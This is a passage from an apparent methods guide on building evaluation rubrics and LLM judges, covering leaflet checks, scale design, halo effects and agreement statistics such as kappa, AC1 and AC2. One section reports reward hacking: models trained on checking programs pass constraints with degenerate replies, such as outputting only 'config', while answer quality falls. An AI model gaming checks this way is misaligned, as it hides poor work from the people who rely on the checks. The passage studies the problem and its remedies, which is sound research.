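| LLM judge only (QwQ-32B) | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Code for length, format and keywords; QwQ-32B for the rest | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Many of these figures are below the 50% that guessing would achieve, probably because a method that gives both responses the same score picks no winner, which counts as an error. The judges did worst on keywords and length. Both judges are older models, and newer ones may count better, but a program can count words exactly with almost no compute.

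*VerIF* also trained a model with each kind of verdict. The model trained with both code and the judge scored 84.5% on IFEval, compared with 81.7% when the judge checked everything and 74.7% when code checked what it could and the rest went unchecked. But on CFBench, a broader test, the model trained with both scored 72%, and one trained only on the judge's verdicts about style and content scored 73%. Adding code seems to help mainly with the constraints that code can check.

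Combining the methods introduces new errors. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-4.1 calls checking programs as needed. The system wrongly passed 23 outputs because GPT-4.1 had altered the text before sending it to the program. The hospital can avoid this by running the word counter directly on the leaflet file.

Later benchmarks extend IFEval. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduces IFBench, which has 58 new types of constraint, and finds that most models overfit to a small set of familiar ones. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) covers Chinese and English prompts with images. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) adapts IFEval's test cases and warns that when a prompt's wording doesn't match its checker, the checker can pass responses that break the constraint or fail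 responses that meet it.

Other successors have moved away from code. *LIFT* (2026) describes two benchmarks, AdvancedIF and ComplexConstraints, in which experts write the criteria, up to 40 for a single prompt. These criteria cover more of what users want, but with so many checks per prompt, even rare errors add up.

### Partial compliance

A leaflet that names three of the five warning signs meets 60% of H3a. A Yes/No check needs a cut-off to turn that fraction into a Yes or No, and the choice of cut-off can matter more than the check's wording.

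*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MOSAIC, a benchmark built from 4,000 writing tasks, such as marketing emails, with up to 20 constraints each. For many constraints, a program calculates how fully the text complies, from 0 to 1. If the limit is 25 words per sentence, the score is the share of sentences within the limit. If the prompt bans certain words, it is the share of banned words that the text avoids. A score of 0.5 or more counts as a pass.

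Under this rule, the leaflet with three of the five warning signs would pass H3a. If the pharmacists' list had five brand names and a leaflet used two of them, it would score 0.6 and pass H4. A leaflet that used none would also pass, so the results would not distinguish them.

The cut-off also affects what the published figures mean. All seven models in the results table passed the sentence-length constraint more than 99.5% of the time, which means that at least half the sentences were short enough in nearly every text. The pass rates don't show how often every sentence was short enough.

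For constraints on meaning, an LLM judge rated compliance out of 10. A score of 5 counted as a pass, although the prompt described it as "neutral". This may help explain why every model passed the ban on contradictions at least 99% of the time. On a sample of 250 responses, the judge's verdicts were still fairly close to those of two human experts, with agreement of 0.82 and 0.83. The experts agreed more with each other, at 0.94.

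InfoBench's stricter rule gives a No for even a minor shortfall, so a leaflet with four of the five warning signs gets the same verdict as one with none. The pharmacists can require all five signs for H3a, since each is there for a reason, and still record the count so that someone revising the leaflet knows when only one is missing.

### Passing the check and defeating its purpose

Suppose a model repeats "Ask your doctor about this tablet" under four headings until the leaflet has 280 words, then adds one sentence with the five warning signs and the emergency number. This leaflet passes all five checks but never tells the patient how to take the tablet. Even a blank page would pass H4, because it contains no brand names.

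Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found that real models do much the same on IFBench. One task was to explain some code without using any word more than five times. A model trained to satisfy checking programs output only the word "config", which passed. On another question, LLM judges gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, a far larger model, 9.33 out of 10 when there was no constraint. After the researchers added a requirement to include exactly five numbers, its answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". This also passed the program's check, but the judges gave it 2.

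Yoon and colleagues then trained small models in five configurations, rewarding them for the share of constraints they met. The average share of IFBench prompts on which the models passed the checks rose from 27% to 45%, while answer quality, rated by GPT-5.6 Sol on a scale of 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the model had already passed the check before training, so the training itself must have caused some of the drop. Awkward constraints might also explain some of it, since they leave less room for a good answer.

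Their remedy adds a bonus for replies that would also look like natural answers to the request without its constraints. The program estimates this from the probability the original model assigns to the reply. When they rewarded high probability without limit, one model learned to write long, repetitive text, because repetition is easy to predict. Its average quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. They then capped the reward at the probability of an ordinary answer. With the cap, the five configurations passed 35% of prompts on average, and quality was 4.59, about the same as before training.

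A simpler way to protect a check is to add a condition that padding cannot meet. In one of Aich and colleagues' examples, each of five study tips earns a point only if it doesn't repeat another tip and shows how to apply the advice. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, gives a reply zero if it is incoherent, excessively repetitive or in the wrong language, however many explicit constraints it meets. For the leaflet, the pharmacists could add a check that the text under each heading gives the patient information on that heading's topic. A person or an LLM judge would have to answer this check, because a program cannot do so reliably.

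### Using disagreement to repair checks

When several raters apply a check, their disagreements reveal ambiguities that even careful authors miss. Van der Kuil and colleagues used such disagreements to revise GRoLTS, a 21-item Yes/No checklist for research papers. It checks whether a paper reports the details of a statistical method that groups people by how they change over time. Five language models applied the checklist to 38 papers on post-traumatic stress disorder that human experts had already scored.

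The language models agreed with the experts least often, about 10% of the time, on an item that asked whether a paper included plots "for each model", meaning each statistical model the paper had tested. The language models tended to answer Yes if they found one plot, while the experts wanted a plot for every statistical model. An item on the size of each group caused the same confusion, so the researchers split it into one question about the final model and another about all the models tested. They also added examples to make other items more specific and dropped four items, including the one about plots, which left 19 after the splits.

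The table compares the models with the experts on the same 38 papers. Kappa measures their agreement on single items, corrected for chance. The rank correlation measures how similarly they rank the papers by total score. Both measures equal 1 when agreement is perfect.

| Model | Kappa, original | Kappa, revised | Rank correlation, original | Rank correlation, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
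| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Qwen Next 80B | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Magistral Small | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

Item-level agreement rose for every model, but better wording may not explain the whole increase. Removing four troublesome items would probably have raised the average even without other changes. The researchers also matched the experts' old answers to the new items where they could, rather than having the experts score the papers again. On papers about two other topics, the revised checklist produced similar overall agreement, which suggests that it works on papers other than those used to develop it, but the researchers did not report how the original would have done on those papers. After the revision, GPT-5 mini agreed with the experts more often on single items but ranked the papers less like they did.

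Some of the changes also altered what the checklist measures. For one original item, raters checked whether a paper reported entropy, a statistic on how cleanly people fall into groups, but only if sorting people into groups was the paper's goal. For the revised item, they check only whether the paper reports entropy. Raters no longer have to work out the goal, but a paper that left out entropy because it didn't need it now gets a No. A "not applicable" answer would have kept the original meaning, but raters would still have had to work out the paper's goal.

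The pharmacists could try the same method on a few dozen drafts, with two raters and an LLM judge. If the raters disagree about H3b, their quotations may show that one accepted "contact us" and the other wanted a phone number. The pharmacists would then decide which reading protects patients, rewrite the check and test it on fresh drafts. Deleting H3b would also end the disagreement, but leaflets that never tell a patient whom to call would then pass.

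## Rating structure and other graded qualities

The pharmacists have kept graded ratings for organisation, clarity and tone. These scales need to be worded as carefully as the Yes/No checks.

### Building a scale for organisation

The author first names one quality and says what it excludes. For the leaflet, organisation means how easily a patient can find a piece of information from the headings and the order of the sections. It excludes the wording, which belongs to clarity (S2), and the number of sections, which H2 covers. Without this definition, a rater might mark down a well-arranged leaflet for its long words, and it would lose points for the same fault under both S1 and S2.

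The author then chooses the number of points. Raters must be able to tell each point from its neighbours, which limits how many a scale can have. The pharmacists choose five and write an anchor and a short example for each.

| Score | Anchor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Each section answers one question a patient would have, nothing is in the wrong section, and the order is sensible | "What this tablet does", "How to take it", "Side effects" and "When to get urgent help", with everything in its place |
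| 4 | As for 5, except that one piece of information other than the dose or the warning signs is in the wrong section | The same headings, but the storage advice is under "Side effects" |
| 3 | The headings lead to the dose and the warning signs, but two or more other pieces are in the wrong section, or the order is confusing | The same headings, but the storage advice is under "Side effects" and the advice on alcohol is under "What this tablet does" |
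| 2 | The headings lead to the dose or to the warning signs, but not to both | "About your tablet", "How to take it", "More information" and "Other information", with the warning signs in the last section |
| 1 | The headings lead to neither, so a patient looking for the dose would have to read the whole leaflet | "General information", "More information", "Other information" and "Further details" |

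If the pharmacists had written only "excellent", "good", "adequate", "weak" and "poor", two careful raters could read the draft in the row for 3 correctly and still score it differently. One might give it a 4 for good organisation because a patient can find the dose and the warning signs at once. The other might give it a 2 for weak organisation because two of the four sections contain something that doesn't belong there. With the anchors in the table, both would give it a 3.

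Words such as "some" and "many" can leave the same gap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares how accurately five judges scored six qualities of essays by learners of English. All five were most accurate on cohesion, whose anchors name devices a reader can point to in the text. They were least accurate on grammar, whose levels differ only in quantifiers such as "many", "some" and "few or no". This is weak evidence about anchors, because the six qualities also differed in other ways, such as description length. Even on cohesion, the judges were off by more than half a level on average.

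Some rubrics describe only the ends of a scale. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) reproduces a Korean writing rubric with 16 criteria and 100 points, 10 of them for organisation. Several criteria have descriptions for three scores, but two five-point criteria on evidence have them only for the lowest and highest, so raters have to decide for themselves what a 3 means.

The last step is to supply sample texts, real drafts that the pharmacists have scored together. They help most where an anchor is still open to interpretation, such as "confusing" in the row for 3. The set should include borderline drafts. It should also include a well-organised leaflet with clumsy sentences, because raters may learn to reward style if every sample that earns a 5 is also well written.

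### The parts of structure

"Organisation" still covers several things, and a longer text can do well on one and badly on another.

| Part | What the rater judges | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Order of ideas | Whether readers meet each point when they need it | The leaflet explains missed doses before it gives the normal dose |
| Completeness of sections | Whether each section holds everything on its topic | Half the side effects are under "How to take it" |
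| Links between sections | Whether the text shows how one section bears on another | "Side effects" lists fainting but doesn't direct the patient to the section on urgent help |
| Hierarchy of headings | Whether main topics and subtopics have the right level | "Headache" has a main heading of its own, alongside "Side effects" |

A single rating can cover all this in a leaflet with four short sections and one level of heading. A survey article, which reviews the research on a topic and may run to dozens of pages, needs more detailed ratings. In *SURVEYFORGE*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2025) built a program that writes such articles, and they wrote a set of rubrics for LLM judges to score them. They started from computer science conferences' guidelines for reviewers but found that these relied heavily on the reviewers' experience, so they split vague ideas such as "topic organization" into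 parts a judge could assess, such as whether any topics appear twice.

Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *SCISAGE*, describe a rival program and score structure differently.

| Rubric | What it scores | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, outline | Topic uniqueness, structural balance, hierarchical clarity, logical organisation | 30, 30, 20 and 20 |
| Yan and colleagues, structure of the full text | Logical flow, hierarchical structure, format and presentation | 35, 35 and 30 |
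| Shi and colleagues, sections | Logical flow within and between sections | One rating from 1 to 5 |
| Shi and colleagues, whole document | Structural coherence, thematic coverage, critical thinking | 0 to 10 each, then averaged |

A judge may not follow this division of points. Yan and colleagues' prompts for the full text tell the judge to return only the total, so nobody can see whether a 74 for structure reflects poor flow or untidy headings. Shi and colleagues' judge reports each part, but two of the three parts of their document score have little to do with structure. In one of their tests, outlines averaged 8.74 for structural coherence and 7.40 for critical thinking, a difference that isn't visible in the combined figure of 8.16.

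### When one quality colours another

Separate ratings are useful only if raters judge each quality independently. A halo effect occurs when a rater's impression of one quality, or of the whole text, affects their ratings of other qualities. For example, a pharmacist who likes a leaflet's calm tone may give its organisation a 4 when the anchors call for a 3.

High correlations between ratings don't prove a halo effect, because a writer who organises well may also write clearly. To test for one despite this, Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, split the texts into two groups for each quality: those whose human score on that quality was close to their scores on the others, and those whose score was very different. A judge with a halo effect should do worse on the second group, because the texts' other qualities bias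 its rating.

The researchers tested ten models on news summaries, conversations, stories and summaries of reviews. Every model did significantly worse on the mixed texts for at least one quality, and on news summaries nearly all did worse for all four. In one example, a judge asked to rate only a summary's relevance also criticised it as disjointed. Human raters agreed about equally well on both groups of texts, so the models probably didn't do worse just because the mixed texts were harder to score.

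Li and Chaturvedi then tried several remedies. The table shows how much each judge's correlation with human scores dropped on the mixed texts, in hundredths and averaged over the four tasks. A smaller drop means a weaker halo effect.

| Judge | One quality at a time | Told to ignore other qualities | All qualities at once | Irrelevant reasons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3 | 18.6 | 18.9 | 16.4 |
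| Gemma 3 27B | 16.1 | 16.3 | 15.2 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4 | 16.1 | 20.5 | 13.9 |

Telling the judge to ignore the other qualities made almost no difference. The method in the last column did better, though most of the gap remained. In this method, the judge writes out its reasons, a model deletes those that concern other qualities, and the judge scores the text again. Breaking each quality into Yes/No questions narrowed the gap on news summaries for all three judges but widened it on conversations, so Yes/No checks don't reliably prevent halo either.

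Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared halo in 12 LLM judges and trained human raters. The study measured halo as the correlation that remained between a rater's scores for different qualities after a statistical model had allowed for each essay's general quality. When judges and people rated the same English essays on the same qualities, the judges showed less halo. On one set of essays, the median judge scored 0.19 and the two human raters 0.36 and 0.47. On another, the median judge scored 0.37 and the people 0.53 and 0.59. The judges showed more halo when the two groups rated different essays, scoring 0.26 on Portuguese exam essays against 0.15 for human raters on English ones. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether judges show more halo than people, because the measure depends so heavily on the essays and the rubric.

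Sunkavalli also had six of the cheaper judges rate each quality in a separate call. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. In Li and Chaturvedi's table, however, rating everything at once was clearly worse only for Qwen. The two experiments measured halo differently and used different texts, so they don't contradict each other, but separate calls may help less on leaflets than they did on exam essays. They are still worth trying because the only drawback is extra computation. Human raters could do something similar by scoring the organisation of every leaflet before going back to score clarity.

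### Bunching at the top and in the middle

Even a judge that considers only organisation may use only part of the scale. Girrbach and colleagues found that their judges' ratings clustered near the top of a 1 to 5 scale. The ratings also clustered on a 1 to 10 scale, where preferred responses often scored above 8 and rejected ones only slightly lower.

Other judges avoid extreme scores, a pattern that *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) notes across several earlier studies. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges tend to give certain scores, such as 4, more often than others, and that reordering the rubric or relabelling the scores usually changes the overall pattern little. Sunkavalli's judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human score, on a scale of 0 to 1,000, and the strongest fifth 216 points below it.

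Part of that pattern is a statistical artefact. Human scores contain errors, so some of the highest scores are too high by chance, and any second rater would tend to score those essays lower. To allow for this, Sunkavalli used four sets of English essays with two human ratings each, sorting the essays by one rating and comparing the judges with the other. The judges' scores were still squeezed together on two sets but not on the third, and on the fourth they were more spread out than the human scores.

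Bunching is harmless if the texts are equally good, but it can also hide real differences, as Shi and colleagues' five-point scale for sections shows. They took the scale from AutoSurvey, an earlier program, and it gives its top score to a tightly structured survey with smooth transitions between sections. When the scores were converted to a scale of 100, SciSage and another recent program both scored 100, while AutoSurvey scored 85. Yet when people compared ten of SciSage's surveys with human-written ones, they criticised one for "poor section design" and called another disjointed. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the scale no longer separates modern systems.

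They had already dealt with bunched scores for two other qualities, language and critical thinking. Almost every text had scored high for language under a 100-point prompt from earlier work, so they switched to scores out of 10, and the results spread out. But they also rewrote the criteria, so that a single informal phrase now rules out full marks for formality. The judge also averages three scores and may use two decimal places, so the new scale allows more distinct values than whole numbers from 0 to 100. The stricter wording may therefore explain more of the spread than the smaller maximum does.

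Yan and colleagues kept a 100-point scale and told the judge to use the full range and avoid "safe" middle scores. The average structure scores of the programs they tested still fell between 72.8 and 79.2. These averages don't show how much individual scores varied, and Yan and colleagues did not report a comparison without the instruction, so its effect is unknown.

For the leaflet, the pharmacists can score a few dozen drafts and see where the ratings fall. If nearly every draft gets a 5 but the pharmacists can still describe differences in organisation that would matter to patients, they should make the top anchor more demanding.

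### Two experiments on the choice of scale

Shi and colleagues changed the range and the wording together, whereas Li, Zhao and colleagues changed only the range in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (January 2026). They used scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 on six benchmarks covering sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, news summaries and open-ended answers.

Six language models first scored all 5,497 items on each scale, and the scores were then converted to a common range. If the numbers on a scale didn't matter, each model's scores would agree almost perfectly across scales. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the average was about 0.95 for toxicity and 0.96 for moral choices, but only 0.74 for open-ended answers. The weakest model, Mistral 7B, scored 0.48 on those answers.

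Twelve graduate students and the same six models scored 150 items, 25 from each benchmark. The students used all three scales in random order, with sessions on the same material about a week apart so they would be less likely to remember their earlier scores. Li and colleagues compared the students' average score for each item with the models' average.

| Scale | Agreement among people | Agreement among models | Agreement between people and models | Average difference, as a share of the scale |
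|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

People and models agreed most when rating on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale. The 0–5 scale led the 0–100 scale by only 0.013, which could easily be chance with 150 items. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison for two of the models at four randomness settings. The 0–5 scale came first or tied for first in six of the eight tests, and the 0–10 scale came last in five.

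The best scale also depended on the task. It was 0–100 for sentence similarity, 0–10 for open-ended answers and 0–5 for the other four tasks. Summaries and open-ended answers are the tasks most like judging a leaflet, but their best scales differed. Agreement on both was also much lower than the overall figures, at no more than 0.58 on any scale.

Raters could use fractions on every scale. A student could write 3.7 on the 0–5 scale, which carries the same information as 7.4 out of 10. The experiment therefore tested the range of numbers. It didn't test discrete scales, so it cannot show how many separate categories a scale should have. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) nevertheless uses a 0–5 scale on the grounds that recent work, apparently this experiment, had found it the best "discrete" scale.

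In October 2026, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, did vary the number of categories. They tested 16 scales that differed in three ways:

- whether the model could use fractions or only whole numbers
- whether the scale had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points
- whether it was centred on zero, as in −2 to +2, or had no negative numbers

Jo and colleagues had five models score the political leaning of 1,700 news sentences, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. They compared pairs of rating scales that differed in only one respect. They converted the scores to a range of 0 to 1 and divided that range into low, middle and high thirds.

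| What changed | Average shift in score | Texts that moved to another third |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions or whole numbers | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Number of points | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Negative numbers or none | 0.085 | 20.3% |

Some of this movement comes from rounding. A three-point scale of whole numbers allows only 0, 0.5 and 1 after conversion. If the underlying scores were spread evenly, rounding them to those values would move them by 0.125 on average, and Jo and colleagues found a shift of 0.146. On a 21-point scale, rounding would account for only about 0.013, but the shift was 0.078. The rest must come from how the models respond to the scale or from randomness in their answers.

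Toxicity was the most sensitive task, with 29% to 40% of texts changing category. Toxicity runs from none to a lot, while sentiment and political leaning run between two opposites. The models seem to have read 0 as "not toxic" even when it was the midpoint of the scale. Similarly, in a 1991 survey experiment that Jo and colleagues describe, people chose the lower half of a scale less often when its labels ran from −5 to +5 than when they ran from 0 to 10. Organisation also runs from little to a lot, so the pharmacists should avoid negative numbers on its scale.

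Adding a rubric hardly changed these results. However, Jo and colleagues' rubrics divided each concept into dimensions for the model to consider rather than describing every point on the scale, so the experiment does not show whether detailed anchors like the leaflet's would make scores steadier.

### Are the steps equal?

Averaging ratings gives the step from 1 to 2 the same weight as the step from 4 to 5, but on the leaflet's scale the lower step matters more. A leaflet that rises from 1 to 2 lets patients find either the dose or the warning signs, when before they could find neither. One that rises from 4 to 5 only moves a minor item to the right section. If one model writes two leaflets that score 1 and 5, and another writes two that score 3, both average 3, even though only the first model has produced a leaflet in which patients can't find the dose.

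Jo and colleagues treat rating scales as ordinal, meaning the scores give an order but not a distance. Shi and colleagues assume equal steps when they convert 1-to-5 ratings into scores out of 100. Yan and colleagues' rubric has unequal steps. Out of 35 points for logical flow, 30 to 35 is exceptional, 20 to 29 indicates minor problems, and 0 to 19 indicates serious problems.

The pharmacists can avoid assuming that the steps between ratings are equal by reporting how many leaflets received each score. If they need an average, they could time patients looking for the dose in leaflets with different ratings. If each extra point saved roughly the same amount of time, that would be some reason to treat the steps as equal.

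### Fine scales or coarse ones

The main argument for a fine scale is that it can record small differences. Girrbach and colleagues' judges often gave tied scores on a scale of 1 to 5, which doesn't help in choosing between two drafts. In their review of earlier research, Li and colleagues say that people judging generated text tend to agree more when they use fine or continuous scales than when they use coarse ones. The survey research reviewed by Jo and colleagues is more mixed, as some studies found that extra points made ratings more consistent and others found that too many made them less so.

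Scores are easier to define on a scale with fewer levels. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of language models, includes a description of every score the judge could give. The developers found that some criteria didn't divide into five levels that even experts could apply accurately, so they used a Yes/No format for those. Although the report mentions studies in which judges without such descriptions matched human ratings better, the developers kept the descriptions because they wanted to know what each score meant.

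The points on a fine scale may also mean very little. With one of the language models Yan and colleagues tested, their program scored 73.8 for structure and AutoSurvey scored 72.8, but the rubric doesn't define how a 74 differs from a 73. The extra digits help only if they reflect something the judge detected.

Rating the parts separately gives finer totals from coarse judgements. Four parts scored from 1 to 5 give 17 possible totals, from 4 to 20, while the rater chooses between only five descriptions at a time. Adding the ratings still assumes that the steps between them are equal, and if a halo effect makes the four ratings rise and fall together, the total will distinguish fewer texts than the 17 possible values suggest.

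For a 300-word leaflet, a scale with five anchored points is a reasonable start. If raters keep confusing two neighbouring points on the trial drafts, the pharmacists can merge them. If most drafts receive the same rating, the pharmacists can split that point, provided they can describe the difference in words.

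## Measuring agreement between raters

The pharmacists will see from the trial drafts where raters disagree, but they also need to know how much. Several statistics measure agreement, and the same set of scores can look excellent on one and poor on another. A mixed rubric needs more than one statistic, because one that suits a Yes/No check may not suit a rating from 1 to 5.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

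Percent agreement is the share of texts to which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it can be high by chance. Two raters who each answered Yes at random 94% of the time, without reading the texts, would agree on about 89% of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For a Yes/No check, p_e is the product of the two raters' shares of Yes verdicts plus the product of their shares of No verdicts. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

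The correction for chance can be large. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of how researchers use human raters to evaluate long generated texts, two coders agreed on 53% of their answers, with a kappa of 0.46. In *Order in the Evaluation Court* (2026), a larger review of evaluation methods, pairs of researchers answered a Yes/No question about each of 90 papers and agreed 75.6% of the time, but their kappa was 0.45. Based on these figures, chance alone would have produced about 56% agreement on the Yes/No question, but only about 13% in the first review, where many questions had more than two possible answers.

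### When nearly every text passes

Kappa gives odd results when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two pharmacists apply H3b, the check on whom to contact, to 100 leaflets and then to another 100, half of which a colleague has deliberately spoiled.

| | Ordinary leaflets | Half spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Both say Yes | 90 | 46 |
| Both say No | 2 | 46 |
| They split, four each way | 8 | 8 |
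| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

On the ordinary leaflets, each pharmacist says Yes 94 times. Chance agreement is therefore 0.94² + 0.06², or 0.887, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or 0.29. With the spoiled leaflets included, each says Yes 50 times, chance agreement falls to 0.5, and kappa is 0.42 / 0.5, or 0.84.

Hard constraints that are easy to meet tend to produce the first pattern. The request states them outright, a model told to include a helpline number usually does, and the hospital would rewrite a prompt that kept failing. Almost every leaflet then passes, and kappa depends on the few that don't. If the pharmacists had both said No to two of the leaflets they disagreed on, one that only the first had passed and one that only the second had passed, kappa would rise from 0.29 to 0.54. The same change in the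 half-spoiled set would raise it only from 0.84 to 0.88. The 0.29 has a rough 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.8, so we can infer very little about the raters from it.

The statistician Kilem Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance. If π is the average of the two raters' shares of Yes verdicts, then

p_e = 2π(1 − π)

For the ordinary leaflets, the agreement expected by chance under AC1 is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06, or 0.113, which makes AC1 0.91. As one verdict becomes more dominant, expected chance agreement rises under kappa's formula and falls under AC1's.

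AC1 is steadier, but it can be high even when raters answer at random. Two raters who said Yes at random 94% of the time would have an expected AC1 of 0.87, not far below the pharmacists' 0.91. Readers also can't tell from the 0.91 that the pharmacists gave 12 No verdicts between them and that only four of those, on two leaflets, matched. The hospital cares most about the leaflets that received a No.

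*Order in the Evaluation Court* reports a check of 120 papers that an automatic filter had discarded, to see whether it had wrongly removed any on text generation. Two people judged each paper. Both said No to 117, and the other three got one Yes and one No. Agreement was 97.5% and AC1 would be about 0.97, but kappa would be about zero because no paper got two Yeses. The low kappa hardly matters here because the aim was to learn whether the filter's mistakes were rare, which the counts show directly.

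The pharmacists instead want to know whether raters can recognise a leaflet that fails. They should test raters on a set with many failures, as in the right-hand column, and separately report how often leaflets fail in ordinary use.

### Coefficients for graded ratings

Plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as serious a disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa makes larger gaps count for more:

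κ_w = 1 − Σ w_ij o_ij / Σ w_ij e_ij

The sums run over every pair of scores i and j. Here, o_ij is the share of texts that get i from one rater and j from the other, and e_ij is the share expected by chance. The weight w_ij is |i − j| for linear weights and (i − j)² for quadratic weights. With quadratic weights, one disagreement of four points counts as much as 16 disagreements of one point.

Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements directly:

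α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same text, and D_e is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the whole pool. The evaluator chooses how to measure disagreement, such as 0 or 1 for a Yes/No check or the squared difference for a rating. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which is useful when each pharmacist has time for only some of the leaflets. Lopsided verdicts are still a problem, as alpha for the ordinary leaflets is also 0.29.

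AC2 extends AC1 to graded ratings by giving partial credit for near misses. On a scale with q points and quadratic weights, two scores i and j earn a credit of 1 − (i − j)² / (q − 1)², and the average credit replaces p_o. The chance term becomes

p_e = T / (q(q − 1)) × Σ π_k(1 − π_k)

where π_k is the share of all ratings at point k and T is the sum of the credits for all q² pairs of scores. On a five-point scale, scores one point apart earn 15/16 of full credit, so AC2 is often very high when raters use only neighbouring points.

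The intraclass correlation, or ICC, compares differences between texts with differences between raters. Li and colleagues used it in their experiment on grading scales, in a version that measures absolute agreement for a single rater:

ICC(A,1) = (MS_I − MS_E) / (MS_I + (k − 1)MS_E + (k/n)(MS_R − MS_E))

For n texts and k raters, the mean squares MS_I, MS_R and MS_E measure the variation between texts, the variation between raters and the remaining variation.

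Li and colleagues chose the ICC over ordinary correlation because correlation ignores a constant difference in strictness. Suppose one pharmacist gives three leaflets 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. Their correlation is 1, but their ICC(A,1) is 2 / 3, or 0.67, because MS_I is 2, MS_R is 1.5 and MS_E is 0. If a leaflet needs at least a 4 to go to the printer, the second pharmacist would approve two and the first only one.

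| Coefficient | Suits | When nearly all scores are the same |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Both; for ratings, add the share within one point | Stays high |
| Cohen's kappa | Yes/No checks, two raters | Unstable, often low |
| Weighted kappa | Graded ratings, two raters | Unstable, often low |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Both, with a suitable measure of disagreement | Unstable, often low |
| AC1 | Yes/No checks | Stays high |
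| AC2 | Graded ratings | Stays high |
| ICC | Graded ratings, when every rater scores every text | Unstable, often low |

### A legal example

Graded ratings have a similar problem when they bunch at the top of the scale. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the legal questions from Italian tax-court judgments, along with the facts, the judge's reasoning and a summary. Two experts with doctorates in tax law wrote guidelines together, using 20 other judgments for practice, then independently rated 28 extracted issues from 1 to 5 on each of nine qualities. The table shows five of those qualities.

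| Quality | Same score | AC2 | Quadratic-weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality of the issue | 64.3% | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Legal language | 89.3% | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Form of the summary | 78.6% | 0.98 | −0.11 |
| Completeness of the summary | 85.7% | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| Outcome | 100% | 1.00 | Undefined |

AC2 was at least 0.93 for all nine qualities, while kappa ranged from −0.11 to 0.74. Generality had the lowest AC2 of the nine but the second-highest kappa. For the outcome, both experts gave every issue a 5, so the formula for kappa divides zero by zero.

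The published averages are enough to reconstruct the scores for the summary's form. One expert gave a 4 to four summaries, the other gave a 4 to two, and all other scores were 5. Kappa is negative because the experts never gave a 4 to the same summary.

Piccioli and colleagues prefer AC2 for these data because it reflects the experts' agreement more accurately. The experts' scores for form never differed by more than a point. But two raters who assigned the same numbers of 4s and 5s at random would have an expected AC2 of about 0.99, slightly above the experts' 0.98. The AC2 is therefore good evidence that both experts thought highly of the summaries, but not that they could identify a slightly weaker one. Kappa can't establish whether they could either, because they gave only six 4s in total.

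### Comparing a check with a scale

Comparing an unweighted kappa for H3b with a quadratic-weighted kappa for organisation doesn't show whether checks are more reliable than ratings. Quadratic weighting counts small disagreements between ratings less than large ones, but a Yes/No check allows only one size of disagreement, so weighting doesn't change its kappa.

Suppose two pharmacists rate the organisation of 100 leaflets on a five-point scale. They give the same rating to 60 leaflets, with 12 at each point. Their ratings of the other 40 differ by one point, with ten leaflets for each pair of neighbouring points. In each group of ten, each pharmacist gives the higher rating to five. On a Yes/No check, they agree on 84 of the 100 leaflets, and each answers Yes for 50.

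| Criterion | Coefficient | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Unweighted kappa | 0.50 |
| Organisation | Linear-weighted kappa | 0.74 |
| Organisation | Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.89 |
| The Yes/No check | Kappa, with any weights | 0.68 |

The ratings look less reliable than the check on the first row and more reliable on the third, although nobody has changed a score.

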